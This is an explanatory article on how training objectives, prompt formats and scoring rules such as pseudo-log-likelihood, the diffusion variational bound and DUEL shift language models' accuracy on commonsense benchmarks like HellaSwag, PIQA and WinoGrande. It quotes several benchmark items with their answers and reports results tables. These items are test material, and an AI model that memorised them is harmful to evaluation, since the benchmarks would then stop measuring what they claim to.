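# How pre-training objectives and input formats change language models' scores on commonsense benchmarks

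## What has to be decided before a language model has a commonsense score?

A commonsense benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as which objects fit inside others, how to improvise a pillow, or what people do after spilling food on the floor. Most adults find the questions easy. Researchers use them to measure how much everyday knowledge language models, the programs behind chatbots, have learned from text, and they report the share of questions each model answers correctly.

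A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text but has no built-in way of picking an option. Whoever runs the test has to turn each question into text and the model's output into a choice, and there are several accepted ways of doing both. Which ones are available depends on the prediction task used to train the model. The score therefore describes a model together with a procedure, but results tables often name only the model.

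### Six benchmarks

The oldest of the six is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Its best-known item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the model must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The sentences are paired this way to keep models from relying on superficial clues, because a clue in the words both versions share would point to the same answer each time and be wrong once. Such sentences are hard to write, and the version most often used has only 273 of them.

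*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used crowdworkers to write tens of thousands of problems of this kind, with a blank in place of the pronoun. A shortened example is "Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so _ had less time to get ready for school." The options are the two names.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can pick what happens next. It takes openings from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and gives each one four possible endings. In an item reprinted in *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024), a man floats in the water while something pulls him along on a water ski. The correct ending is that he "struggles a little bit as he talks about it". In the wrong ones, he mounts the ski and tears off at speed, goes over several speeds while trying to stay upright, or sits in a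 boat with three other people. The right choice is not very obvious. An ending counts as correct because it came next in the original text, whether or not a reader would have guessed it.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers physical know-how by pairing a goal with two solutions that often differ by a word or two. In one example, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions differ in whether one blows into a tin can or a trash bag before tying it with a rubber band.

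*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of short questions with short answers. In one example, the model must choose where someone can stand "on a river to see water falling without getting wet": waterfall, bridge, valley, stream or bottom. The answer is bridge. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Social IQa, a benchmark of questions about people. In one example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

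| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2 | 50% | 96.5% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% |

The human scores in the table are only a rough upper limit for models. The HellaSwag figure is the majority vote of five crowdworkers and the WinoGrande figure that of three, and a majority vote is more accurate than the average voter. For the Winograd sentences, Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the 96.5% in the table, while an earlier study found 92.1%. Bisk and colleagues reviewed the items their models had been marked wrong on and found that some of the models' answers were correct. They expected that programs trained on enough web text might one day pass the human score.

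Raw percentages on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on PIQA, but half of the way on CommonsenseQA. Some papers, such as *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), therefore report chance-corrected scores, which set guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100.

### What a language model is trained to predict

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but the product soon becomes tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms instead. This sum, called the log-probability, is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. For example, two tokens with probabilities of one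 half and one tenth have a joint probability of one twentieth, or a log-probability of about −3. Each further token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so longer answers tend to score lower.

Pre-training produces a base model from raw text using a single kind of prediction task, the pre-training objective. Developers usually then train the base model on instructions and good responses to make a tuned model, the kind people chat with. The difference matters for testing because a base model given a question may continue with another question, as a worksheet would, instead of answering.

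Most current models are trained with the autoregressive objective, also called causal language modeling, in which the model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a compact definition. After "A man puts bread in a", a well-trained model gives "toaster" a high probability.

The masked objective uses the context on both sides of the token being predicted. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the rest of the passage, so that "toaster" could help it recover "bread". *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) reduces the causal and masked objectives to idealized versions that differ only in the context available for each prediction.

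BERT also helped determine which questions went into the benchmarks. To build HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues generated wrong endings with an autoregressive model, GPT, and kept replacing the ones that BERT could easily tell from human writing. Bisk and colleagues used BERT to remove PIQA items with telltale patterns. BERT came last of the three models they tested, which did not surprise them because they had built the set to be hard for it. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more data. BERT still came first on HellaSwag, so the handicap is not uniform. But questions that a masked model helped to select are not entirely neutral for comparing masked models with others.

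Span-filling is related to the masked objective. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 models, a single marker replaces a whole run of hidden tokens, and the model has to write the missing tokens without being told how many there are. Span-filling is still a reference point for new designs. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), for example, aims for a design that performs as well and makes better use of each training batch.

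Masked diffusion varies how much of the text is hidden during training, whereas BERT hid a fixed share. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model trained with a share that varies at random from none of the text to all of it. Because LLaDA trains on some passages that are almost entirely hidden, it can also write, starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up to 12 trillion tokens of text with a successor, iLLaDA.

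### One item in four forms

This HellaSwag-style item is adapted from one in *Models Know Models Best* (2026), by Lee, Jung and colleagues. A man puts bread in a toaster and presses the lever. A minute later, he (1) takes out the toast, (2) waters the garden, (3) starts driving, or (4) opens a textbook.

In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the opening:

> A man puts bread in a toaster and presses the lever. A minute later, he

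The tester appends "takes out the toast", records the log-probability of those words, and does the same for the endings about the garden, the driving and the textbook. The ending with the highest score is the model's answer. The four endings never appear together in the input, so the model cannot compare them. In WinoGrande the blank falls mid-sentence, so one common method is to fill in each name in turn and compare the scores of the two complete sentences.

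The symbol format looks like a school exam:

> Context: A man puts bread in a toaster and presses the lever. A minute later, he
>
> A. takes out the toast.
> B. waters the garden.
> C. starts driving.
> D. opens a textbook.
>
> Completion:

Here the tester compares the probabilities of four possible next tokens, the letters A to D. The wording of the endings no longer affects the score directly, but the model has to connect each letter with its ending, which the cloze format doesn't require.

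In the generation format, the prompt again lists the endings and adds an instruction, such as to give the letter of the most likely one. The model writes a response, which may start with a few sentences of reasoning, and a separate program searches the response for the choice. *Global PIQA* (2025), a collection of PIQA-style questions in more than 100 languages, allows up to 2,048 tokens for the response and then looks for matching text. A model that chooses the toast can lose the point if the program doesn't recognize its phrasing.

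The fourth form, a fine-tuned classifier, was standard when most of these benchmarks came out. The tester adds a small new layer to a pre-trained model and trains both on labeled items from the benchmark, tens of thousands of them for HellaSwag. BERT receives four inputs, one per ending. Each consists of a special classification marker, the sentence about the toaster, a separator, the ending, and a final separator. The new layer converts the model's internal state at the classification marker into a single number, and the ending with the highest number is the model's answer.

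Even when a classifier produces the score, the pre-training objective affects where the classification marker goes. Sap and colleagues put it first for BERT and last for GPT, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole item only when it reaches the end. A classifier's score also depends on how the extra training went. Bisk and colleagues found that some settings left their models scoring close to chance, and they reported the best setting of those they tried.

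### The choices behind a single number

By the time a percentage appears under the heading "HellaSwag", someone has settled at least the following:

- The pre-training objective. The tester usually inherits this one. An autoregressive model yields the log-probability of an ending directly, and a masked model does not.
- The format: cloze, symbol, generation or classifier.
- The scoring rule, meaning the procedure that turns token probabilities into one number per option. The generation format needs a rule for extracting the answer instead.
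- Normalization, mostly a matter for the cloze format. To offset the disadvantage of long endings, Lee and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. Others divide by characters, and *Global PIQA* divides by bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that an ending has without the question.
- How many solved examples precede the question in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried none, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They drew the examples at random and averaged over five draws, since the selection can matter too.
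- The wording. Talmor and colleagues had already tried two versions in 2018. In one they put the candidate "wall" after the question "What is usually next to a door?", and in the other they turned the pair into the statement "Wall is usually next to a door".
- The items themselves. The answers to WinoGrande's test set are not public, so researchers commonly report results on the 1,267 validation items, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains.

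None of these choices is eccentric. Two careful teams can make different ones and publish their results under the same heading.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

These tests have little left to measure in the strongest systems. Fine-tuned models passed 90% on the Winograd sentences in 2019, and Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving them was no proof of common sense. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, compared with 94% for people. The 2026 version of *Global PIQA* reports results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and some of the closed systems average over 90% across all its languages. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in that comparison, averages 82.4% on the questions that are the same in every language, and 91.0% on those questions in languages with plenty of training text. These are not scores on the English PIQA, but a system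 that does this well in over a hundred languages probably has little room to improve on a similar English test. The remaining failures are mostly in languages such as Ekpeye and Idoma, both spoken in Nigeria.

Researchers routinely use commonsense benchmarks to evaluate base models. A small base model cannot hold a conversation or work through a long problem, but it can assign probabilities to endings, and its scores still have plenty of room to rise. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model performs worse when most of its internal units stay at zero for any given token. They trained ordinary and sparse versions with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and compared them on seven tasks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. Average accuracy for the ordinary models rose from 40.4% at the smallest size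 to 49.1% at the largest, and the sparse versions stayed within 0.3 points. Researchers now typically use commonsense benchmarks this way, to check whether a change in architecture or training recipe lowers performance. The quirks of the scoring procedure matter less in such a comparison because both models are scored the same way.

These decisions matter more when the models are of different types. Nie and colleagues list HellaSwag scores for four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: 79.0% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5, and 76.6%, 73.3% and 70.5% for the diffusion models iLLaDA, Dream and LLaDA. They scored iLLaDA with a rule they devised for multiple-choice questions and took the other three scores from earlier reports.

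## How is an answer scored under each training objective?

Take a question with two candidate answers, each two tokens long. Candidate A is one rare word that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits into two pieces. Candidate B consists of two common words. Suppose a model, given the question, assigns these probabilities:

| Candidate | First token, second unknown | Second token, given the first | First token, given the second |
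|---|---|---|---|
| A (one rare word) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B (two common words) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is typical. A rare word is hard to guess, but once half of it is visible, the other half is almost certain. Common words are easier to guess, but seeing one helps less in guessing another. The winning candidate depends on which columns the score includes, and the pre-training objective limits which columns can be included.

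### Autoregressive models and the chain rule

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. In logarithms, for a question $c$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\log p(y \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid c, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th.

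An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens sum to the exact log-likelihood of the answer given the question. Scoring an answer takes only one forward pass, meaning one run of the network over its input, so a question with four options takes four passes. The input is the question followed by the answer, and the pass produces predictions at every position. Each prediction can use only earlier tokens, so including the full answer in the input does not reveal the token being predicted.

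Candidate A scores 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and candidate B scores 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060, about three times as high. A scores lower almost entirely because its first token has a low probability.

### Masked models and the pseudo-log-likelihood

BERT's predictions use the tokens on both sides, and a sentence's probability does not break down into predictions of that kind, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) explains, so there is no chain rule to apply. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested it widely and helped to make it standard. The tester masks one token, records the log-probability of the original token given everything else, restores it, and moves on to the next:

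$$\text{PLL}(y \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid c, y_{\setminus i}),$$

where $y_{\setminus i}$ is the answer without its $i$-th token. Each token needs its own masked copy of the text, so a ten-token answer takes ten passes.

Now A scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and B scores 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105. A's score is about eight times B's, although the probabilities in the table have not changed.

A's pseudo-likelihood is high because each half of the word is predicted with the other half visible, and the score never includes the probability of guessing the word with both halves hidden. For the same reason, the score is not a likelihood. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Ten rare words with the same numbers as A would have a combined probability of 0.19, but their pseudo-likelihoods would add up to 8.55.

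Salazar and colleagues score the phrase "San Francisco" with no surrounding context. GPT-2, an autoregressive model, gives it a log-probability of −8.693, the sum of −7.749 for "San" and −0.944 for "Francisco". RoBERTa gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.006, the sum of −0.006 and −1.000. The two scores for "Francisco" are nearly the same. Almost all of the difference comes from "San", which is hard to predict at the start of a text but trivial to predict when the next word, "Francisco", is visible.

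They counted this as an advantage because they were choosing among candidate speech transcripts and translations. The recording or source text already supplied evidence for a rare phrase, and they wanted to know whether the words fitted together. In a commonsense question, the answer also has to fit the question. The question is part of the context for every prediction, but it adds little when the rest of a rare word is visible. An answer can therefore score well because its parts belong together, even if it is wrong.

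### Masking several tokens in a row

The problem is worst for words that the tokenizer splits. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) give the example of "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The word may be surprising in its sentence, but "so" is easy to predict when "uven" and "ir" follow it. Kauf and Ivanova scored short sentences in which BERT's tokenizer split about a fifth of the words. Sentences with more tokens should on average be less probable, as they were under GPT-2, but they tended to score higher under BERT's pseudo-log-likelihood.

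Kauf and Ivanova fix this by masking the later pieces of the same word along with the target. Candidate A then scores 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, as under the chain rule. Candidate B still scores 0.105 because its tokens belong to separate words, so B wins. They also tried masking the whole word when scoring each of its pieces, but this penalizes rare words too heavily because the model must predict each piece without seeing the others.

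Word boundaries do not solve the problem for "San Francisco", whose parts are separate words. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, therefore ignores them and masks the target together with the next two tokens, whatever they are. *Dual-objective Language Models* gives the general form, with $n$ masks in a row:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p\big(y_i \mid c,\; y_{<i},\; \text{masks at } i,\dots,i+n-1,\; y_{\geq i+n}\big).$$

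With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary pseudo-log-likelihood. With $n = 2$, the two candidates score 0.019 and 0.060, the same as under the chain rule. Once $n$ reaches the length of the answer, the model predicts every token with only masks to its right, so the score becomes a left-to-right product.

The evaluations in *Dual-objective Language Models* used both one mask and six masks and kept the better result for each task. For answers of up to six tokens, which should cover most of CommonsenseQA, the six-mask score is the product of the answer's token probabilities, predicted left to right. The paper's stated reason for the extra masks is that a single mask could underestimate the probability of words split into several tokens, but Kauf and Ivanova's measurements suggest that a single mask overestimates it.

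However many masks are used, masked scoring also differs from the chain rule because the masks reveal how many tokens are missing. A row of three masks, for example, rules out longer and shorter alternatives. Kauf and Ivanova list this as a limitation of their method, and it applies equally to the rules for masked diffusion models below.

### Masked diffusion and the variational bound

A masked diffusion model can write text, so it has a definite probability of writing a given answer. This probability is hard to compute because it is a sum over all the orders in which the model can fill in the masks. *See Every Block Once* (2026) puts the number of orders at about $L!$ (the product of all whole numbers up to $L$) for an answer of $L$ tokens. HellaSwag endings average 29 tokens in LLaDA's tokenization (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, *DUEL*, 2026). An ending of that length has roughly $10^{31}$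 possible orders.

Testers use the variational bound instead, a lower limit that they can estimate:

$$\log p(y \mid c) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde{y}}\left( \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p(y_i \mid c, \tilde{y}) \right).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random draws. For each draw, the tester picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each answer token with probability $t$, which produces the partly masked answer $\tilde{y}$. The model predicts the masked tokens in one forward pass, and the tester adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens at the masked positions and divides the sum by $t$. The training loss is the same expression applied to whole texts, with its sign reversed.

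*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the factor $1/t$ as normalizing by the fraction of tokens masked. When $t$ is 0.25, the sum covers about a quarter of the answer's tokens, so dividing by 0.25 scales it up to the full length.

The factor $1/t$ also sets the balance between easy and hard predictions. A two-token answer involves four predictions: each token with the other masked, and each token with the other visible. Averaged over all values of $t$, the factor gives each prediction a weight of one half. The bound is then the average of two log-probabilities, one for filling in the answer from left to right and one for filling it in from right to left. Without the factor, the weights would be one third for predictions with both tokens masked and one sixth for the others, and they would add up to one instead of two, the number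 of tokens. Turok and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens, the bound equals the average log-probability over all orders of filling them in, with each order equally likely.

The bound is a lower limit on the log-likelihood of a model that unmasks tokens in random order. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average of probabilities, while the bound is the average of their logarithms, which is never greater (Jensen's inequality).

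Sampling adds noise, as candidate A shows. Suppose the model gives A's second token a probability of 0.0211 when both tokens are masked. At $t = 0.5$ there are four equally likely ways to mask the answer. Masking nothing contributes 0, masking only the second token −0.10, masking only the first −0.21, and masking both −15.54. The average is −3.96, the logarithm of 0.019, but no single draw is close to it. A tester who takes only a few draws may therefore rank the candidates by chance.

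LLaDA's published protocol takes 128 draws per candidate, whereas an autoregressive model of the same size needs one pass. *Dual-objective Language Models* reduced the noise by spacing the values of $t$ evenly, but still needed at least 256 values for accurate estimates, so it used the pseudo-log-likelihood as its standard bidirectional score.

Some diffusion models generate text one block of tokens at a time, from left to right. To score an answer, their developers can apply the chain rule across blocks and a bound within each block. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that adds numerical noise to tokens instead of masking them.

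### DUEL: replaying the order of generation

The bound describes a model that unmasks tokens in random order, and Turok and colleagues point out that large diffusion models do not generate that way. LLaDA and its successors use a fixed rule, such as revealing the position with the most confident prediction first. Under a fixed rule, only one order can lead to any given answer, so every other term in the enormous sum is zero. What remains is easy to compute. DUEL, short for Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood, does it as follows:

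1. Show the model the question and a fully masked answer.
2. Run the network to get a probability for every possible token at every masked position.
3. Apply the model's unmasking rule to find the position it would reveal next.
4. Add the log-probability of the candidate's token at that position, then reveal that token.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no masks are left.

The procedure is generation with one change: the tester reveals the candidate's token where the model would have drawn its own. If $i_k$ is the position revealed at step $k$, the score is

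$$\log p_F(y \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p(y_{i_k} \mid c, y_{i_1}, \dots, y_{i_{k-1}}),$$

where the unmasking rule $F$ determines each $i_k$ from the question and the tokens revealed so far. The rule is fixed, but the order can differ between candidates, because different revealed tokens lead to different predictions. If $F$ is "leftmost mask first", the formula has the same shape as the chain rule, and the two candidates score 0.019 and 0.060.

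DUEL's likelihood is exact for one combination of network and unmasking rule. The same weights give an answer a different likelihood if the rule changes or if the model reveals a different number of tokens at once. If a model revealed both tokens of A in one step, it would draw them independently, and DUEL would give A a probability of 0.02 × 0.0211, or about 0.0004. That is the correct probability for a model that reveals two tokens at a time, and it shows how badly such a model handles split words. DUEL does not cover models that choose positions at random or mask tokens again after revealing them.

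Scoring one token per step takes as many passes as there are tokens in the answer. On the six multiple-choice tasks Turok and colleagues tested, this averaged 18 to 29 passes per option, compared with 128 for estimating the bound. For long texts, estimating the bound takes fewer passes because the number of draws does not have to grow with length.

### iLLaDA's confidence rule

The rule that Nie and colleagues devised for iLLaDA looks almost the same. It also starts from a fully masked answer, reveals the candidate's tokens one by one, and adds up their log-probabilities. The difference lies in how it selects the next position. DUEL with the greedy-confidence rule goes to the position where the model's top prediction, whatever token that may be, has the highest probability:

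$$i_k = \arg\max_{i \text{ masked}} \; \max_{v} \; p(v \text{ at } i \mid c, \text{revealed tokens}),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The iLLaDA rule goes to the position where the candidate's own token has the highest probability:

$$i_k = \arg\max_{i \text{ masked}} \; p(y_i \mid c, \text{revealed tokens}).$$

This second formula contains $y_i$, a token that is still masked. A model cannot generate text this way, because it would need the finished answer to choose which token to fill in first. The formula also gives each candidate an order that suits its own tokens.

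For example, suppose the only possible answers are "hot" or "cold" followed by "tea" or "milk". With both words masked, the network gives "hot" 0.9, "cold" 0.1, and each drink 0.5. Revealing the first word doesn't change the drinks' probabilities, but revealing either drink raises "cold" to 0.2. DUEL always starts with the first word, because "hot" has the highest probability. The iLLaDA rule starts with the drink whenever the candidate contains "cold", because the drink's 0.5 is higher than the 0.1 for "cold".

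| Answer | DUEL with greedy confidence | iLLaDA's confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| hot milk | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| cold tea | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| cold milk | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The DUEL scores add up to 1, as probabilities must, but the iLLaDA scores do not. Nie and colleagues state that their score "is not a likelihood estimate". They propose it for ranking a short list of answers, and chose it because it picked the right answer more often than the bound did.

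### When the order should make no difference

The invented network's probabilities are inconsistent. If "cold" has a probability of 0.2 with tea and 0.2 with milk, and there are no other drinks, it should also have a probability of 0.2 before the drink is known, but the network assigned it 0.1.

In a network without such contradictions, all the conditional probabilities would come from a single joint distribution, and then

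$$p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1) = p(y_1, y_2) = p(y_2)\,p(y_1 \mid y_2).$$

The same holds for longer answers, so every order of unmasking would give the same likelihood. For candidate A, consistency requires the second token to have a probability of 0.019 / 0.90, or about 0.0211, when both tokens are masked, which is the figure used above. If the network gave it 0.05 instead, filling in A from right to left would yield 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, compared with 0.019 from left to right. A model that picked one of these orders at random would generate A with probability 0.032, while the variational bound corresponds to only 0.029. Turok and colleagues prove that the two values are equal only if every order gives the same likelihood.

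Real networks show this inconsistency. Turok and colleagues measured the perplexity of a 110-million-parameter diffusion model on 1,000 stretches of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, and lower is better. When the model revealed one token at a time, its perplexity was 21.46 from left to right, 22.04 with the most confident position first, and 22.35 when it started where its top prediction was furthest ahead of the runner-up. The weights and texts were the same each time, so a consistent network would have had the same perplexity in all three orders.

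A masked diffusion model's predictions can be inconsistent with one another because the model is trained on each one separately. They would be guaranteed to agree only if the model had learned all of them perfectly. An autoregressive model cannot have this inconsistency because it predicts in only one order.

The pseudo-log-likelihood does not follow any order of unmasking, because it uses each token to help predict the other. Candidate A ranks higher under the pseudo-log-likelihood and candidate B ranks higher under the chain rule, even though their probabilities are compatible with a perfectly consistent network. A disagreement between these two rules is therefore not evidence of a fault in the network.

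If a network's predictions were consistent with one another, the variational bound, DUEL and iLLaDA's confidence rule would all give an answer the same score, apart from sampling noise in the bound. When one method selects better answers than another using the same weights, the improvement comes from that noise or from inconsistencies in the network's predictions.

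## How much does one model's score move when only the scoring rule changes?

Several research groups have scored the same model weights on the same questions under two or more scoring rules. On commonsense benchmarks, the resulting accuracies differ by from under half a point to almost seven points. Seven points is more than the difference between some models and versions more than twice their size.

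### One network with two modes

*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) introduced models that can predict text either from left to right or by filling in masks. The same network can therefore be used to score an answer by its exact autoregressive likelihood or by the variational bound. Yang and colleagues scored answers both ways and also tested their own noise-based models, Sigma.

| Model | Scored by | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
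|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B | autoregressive likelihood | 70.39 | 78.24 | 70.32 | 69.61 |
| Nemotron 3B | diffusion bound | 64.90 | 73.78 | 68.75 | 69.70 |
| Sigma 3B | autoregressive likelihood | 69.98 | 77.64 | 69.46 | 68.50 |
| Sigma 3B | diffusion bound | 65.64 | 73.61 | 69.93 | 67.66 |
| Nemotron 8B | autoregressive likelihood | 76.09 | 79.76 | 75.93 | 74.88 |
| Nemotron 8B | diffusion bound | 71.47 | 77.31 | 73.88 | 76.01 |
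| Sigma 8B | autoregressive likelihood | 75.70 | 80.41 | 76.48 | 74.58 |
| Sigma 8B | diffusion bound | 69.03 | 76.44 | 75.22 | 73.96 |

Scoring by the bound instead of autoregressive likelihood lowers HellaSwag scores by 4.3 to 6.7 points and PIQA scores by 2.5 to 4.5 points. On PIQA, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron scored by the bound (77.3%) scores lower than the 3-billion-parameter Nemotron scored by autoregressive likelihood (78.2%). Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the smaller model knew more about physical objects.

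Nemotron is a better test of the scoring rule's effect than Sigma. Sigma has separate input embeddings and output layers for its two modes, so part of its score difference may come from those weights rather than the scoring rule.

MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, helps to locate the cause. Its scored answers are single tokens, so they can be unmasked in only one order and the bound is exact. On MMLU, the larger Nemotron does slightly better in diffusion mode, and the smaller one does equally well in both modes. Nemotron's masked predictions are evidently not worse in general, and the deficit appears when the answers are longer. Longer answers require averaging over random orders and introduce sampling noise. Their scores may also be affected by a mismatch with training, in which the models always filled in blocks of exactly 32 tokens. Most candidate answers are shorter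 and a few are longer, so Yang and colleagues had to assume that the models would work at other lengths.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* reduced the noise by drawing a number $n$ from 1 to the answer's length $L$, masking exactly $n$ tokens, and multiplying the sum of their log-probabilities by $L/n$, instead of masking each token with probability $t$. The average is the same, but the draws vary less. For the two-token candidate A in the previous section, masking one token gives −0.10 or −0.21 and masking both gives −7.77, while masking each token with probability $t = 0.5$ gives values from 0 to −15.54. The paper needed 128 draws for stable results when it fixed the number of masked tokens, compared with over 1,000 when it masked each token with probability $t$.

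### Replacing the bound with an exact likelihood

Turok and colleagues measured how much using the bound lowers scores. They scored LLaDA-8B on six multiple-choice tasks, first with 128 draws of the bound and then with DUEL's exact likelihood. They tried taking the positions in order of the model's confidence, highest first, as LLaDA does when it generates text, and also going left to right.

| Task | Bound | DUEL, most confident first | DUEL, left to right |
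|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| PIQA | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Average of six tasks | 54.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |

The average gains of 2.5 and 4.2 points come mostly from reading-comprehension and logic questions. The largest gain is 9.7 points, on reading passages from the US law school admission test. Turok and colleagues kept only tasks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, because the order of unmasking hardly matters for short answers. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much scores would change on a benchmark with short answers, such as CommonsenseQA. HellaSwag gained the least of the six tasks, even though its answers are the longest.

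A gain of 1.3 points on PIQA is only 24 questions out of 1,838. That gain would be barely distinguishable from chance if, for example, DUEL turned 87 wrong answers into right ones and 63 right answers into wrong ones. Chance is less likely because a second measure, the Brier score, also improved on all six tasks under both orders. Turok and colleagues computed it by converting the scores into a probability for each option and taking the squared distance between those probabilities and the correct answer. With the most confident position first, the Brier score fell from 0.420 to 0.409 on PIQA and from 0.626 to 0.610 on HellaSwag.

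If Nemotron behaves like LLaDA, scoring with a bound instead of an exact likelihood explains little of its 4.6-point deficit on HellaSwag but perhaps half or more of its 2.5-point deficit on PIQA.

The correction matters more for comparisons between families of models. An earlier study estimated that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as the autoregressive objective to reach the same loss (the average negative log-probability per token of unseen text). It scored the autoregressive models exactly and the diffusion models by the bound. Turok and colleagues took the same trained models, with 19 million to about 1 billion parameters, and re-scored the diffusion ones with DUEL from left to right, the order closest to autoregressive generation. At the largest training budget, this reduced the estimated compute multiple from 15.9 to 9.4.

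This comes from a small change in loss. At that budget the autoregressive loss is 2.436, and the diffusion loss is 2.897 by the bound and 2.825 by DUEL. DUEL closes only about a sixth of the gap in loss, but loss falls so slowly with extra compute that the compute multiple shrinks by 41%. At the smallest budget it shrinks by 31%, from 14.6 to 10.0. So over a third of a widely quoted difference between the two objectives came from the way researchers measured it. The remaining factor of nine concerns how well the models predict text and does not translate directly into accuracy on commonsense questions.

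### iLLaDA's gain from its own rule

Nie and colleagues compared the bound with their confidence rule, under which the order of unmasking depends on the candidate's own tokens. With the same iLLaDA weights, the confidence rule raised the score on HellaSwag from 74.3% to 76.6%, on PIQA from 77.2% to 78.5%, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 60.2% to 60.8%.

The HellaSwag gain is about three times the gain from scoring LLaDA with DUEL with the most confident position first. Either iLLaDA's predictions depend more on order than LLaDA's do, or the rule raises the score by using tokens that are still masked. Scoring iLLaDA with DUEL would distinguish between the two explanations.

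The rule also affects how iLLaDA compares with other models. iLLaDA scores 76.6% on HellaSwag, 6.1 points above the original LLaDA's 70.5%. LLaDA's figure is close to the 70.7% that Turok and colleagues measured with the bound, so it probably reflects the bound too. With the bound for both models, the improvement is 3.8 points, and the other 2.3 come from the new rule. iLLaDA also leads the autoregressive Qwen2.5 by an average of 0.6 points across eight benchmarks. Replacing iLLaDA's HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge scores with those from the bound cuts that lead to about 0.3.

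### One mask or several

*Dual-objective Language Models* measured pseudo-log-likelihoods with one to six masks in a row, using 470-million-parameter models trained on both the autoregressive and the masked diffusion objective. The table shows scores for a model trained with equal weight on the two objectives and 32 passes over the training text. The published scores are chance-corrected, and the table converts them to ordinary accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, a chance-corrected 29.4 becomes 20 + 0.8 × 29.4 = 43.5%.

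| Benchmark | 1 mask | 2 masks | 3 masks | 4 masks | 5 masks | 6 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 43.5 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Social IQa | 40.9 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
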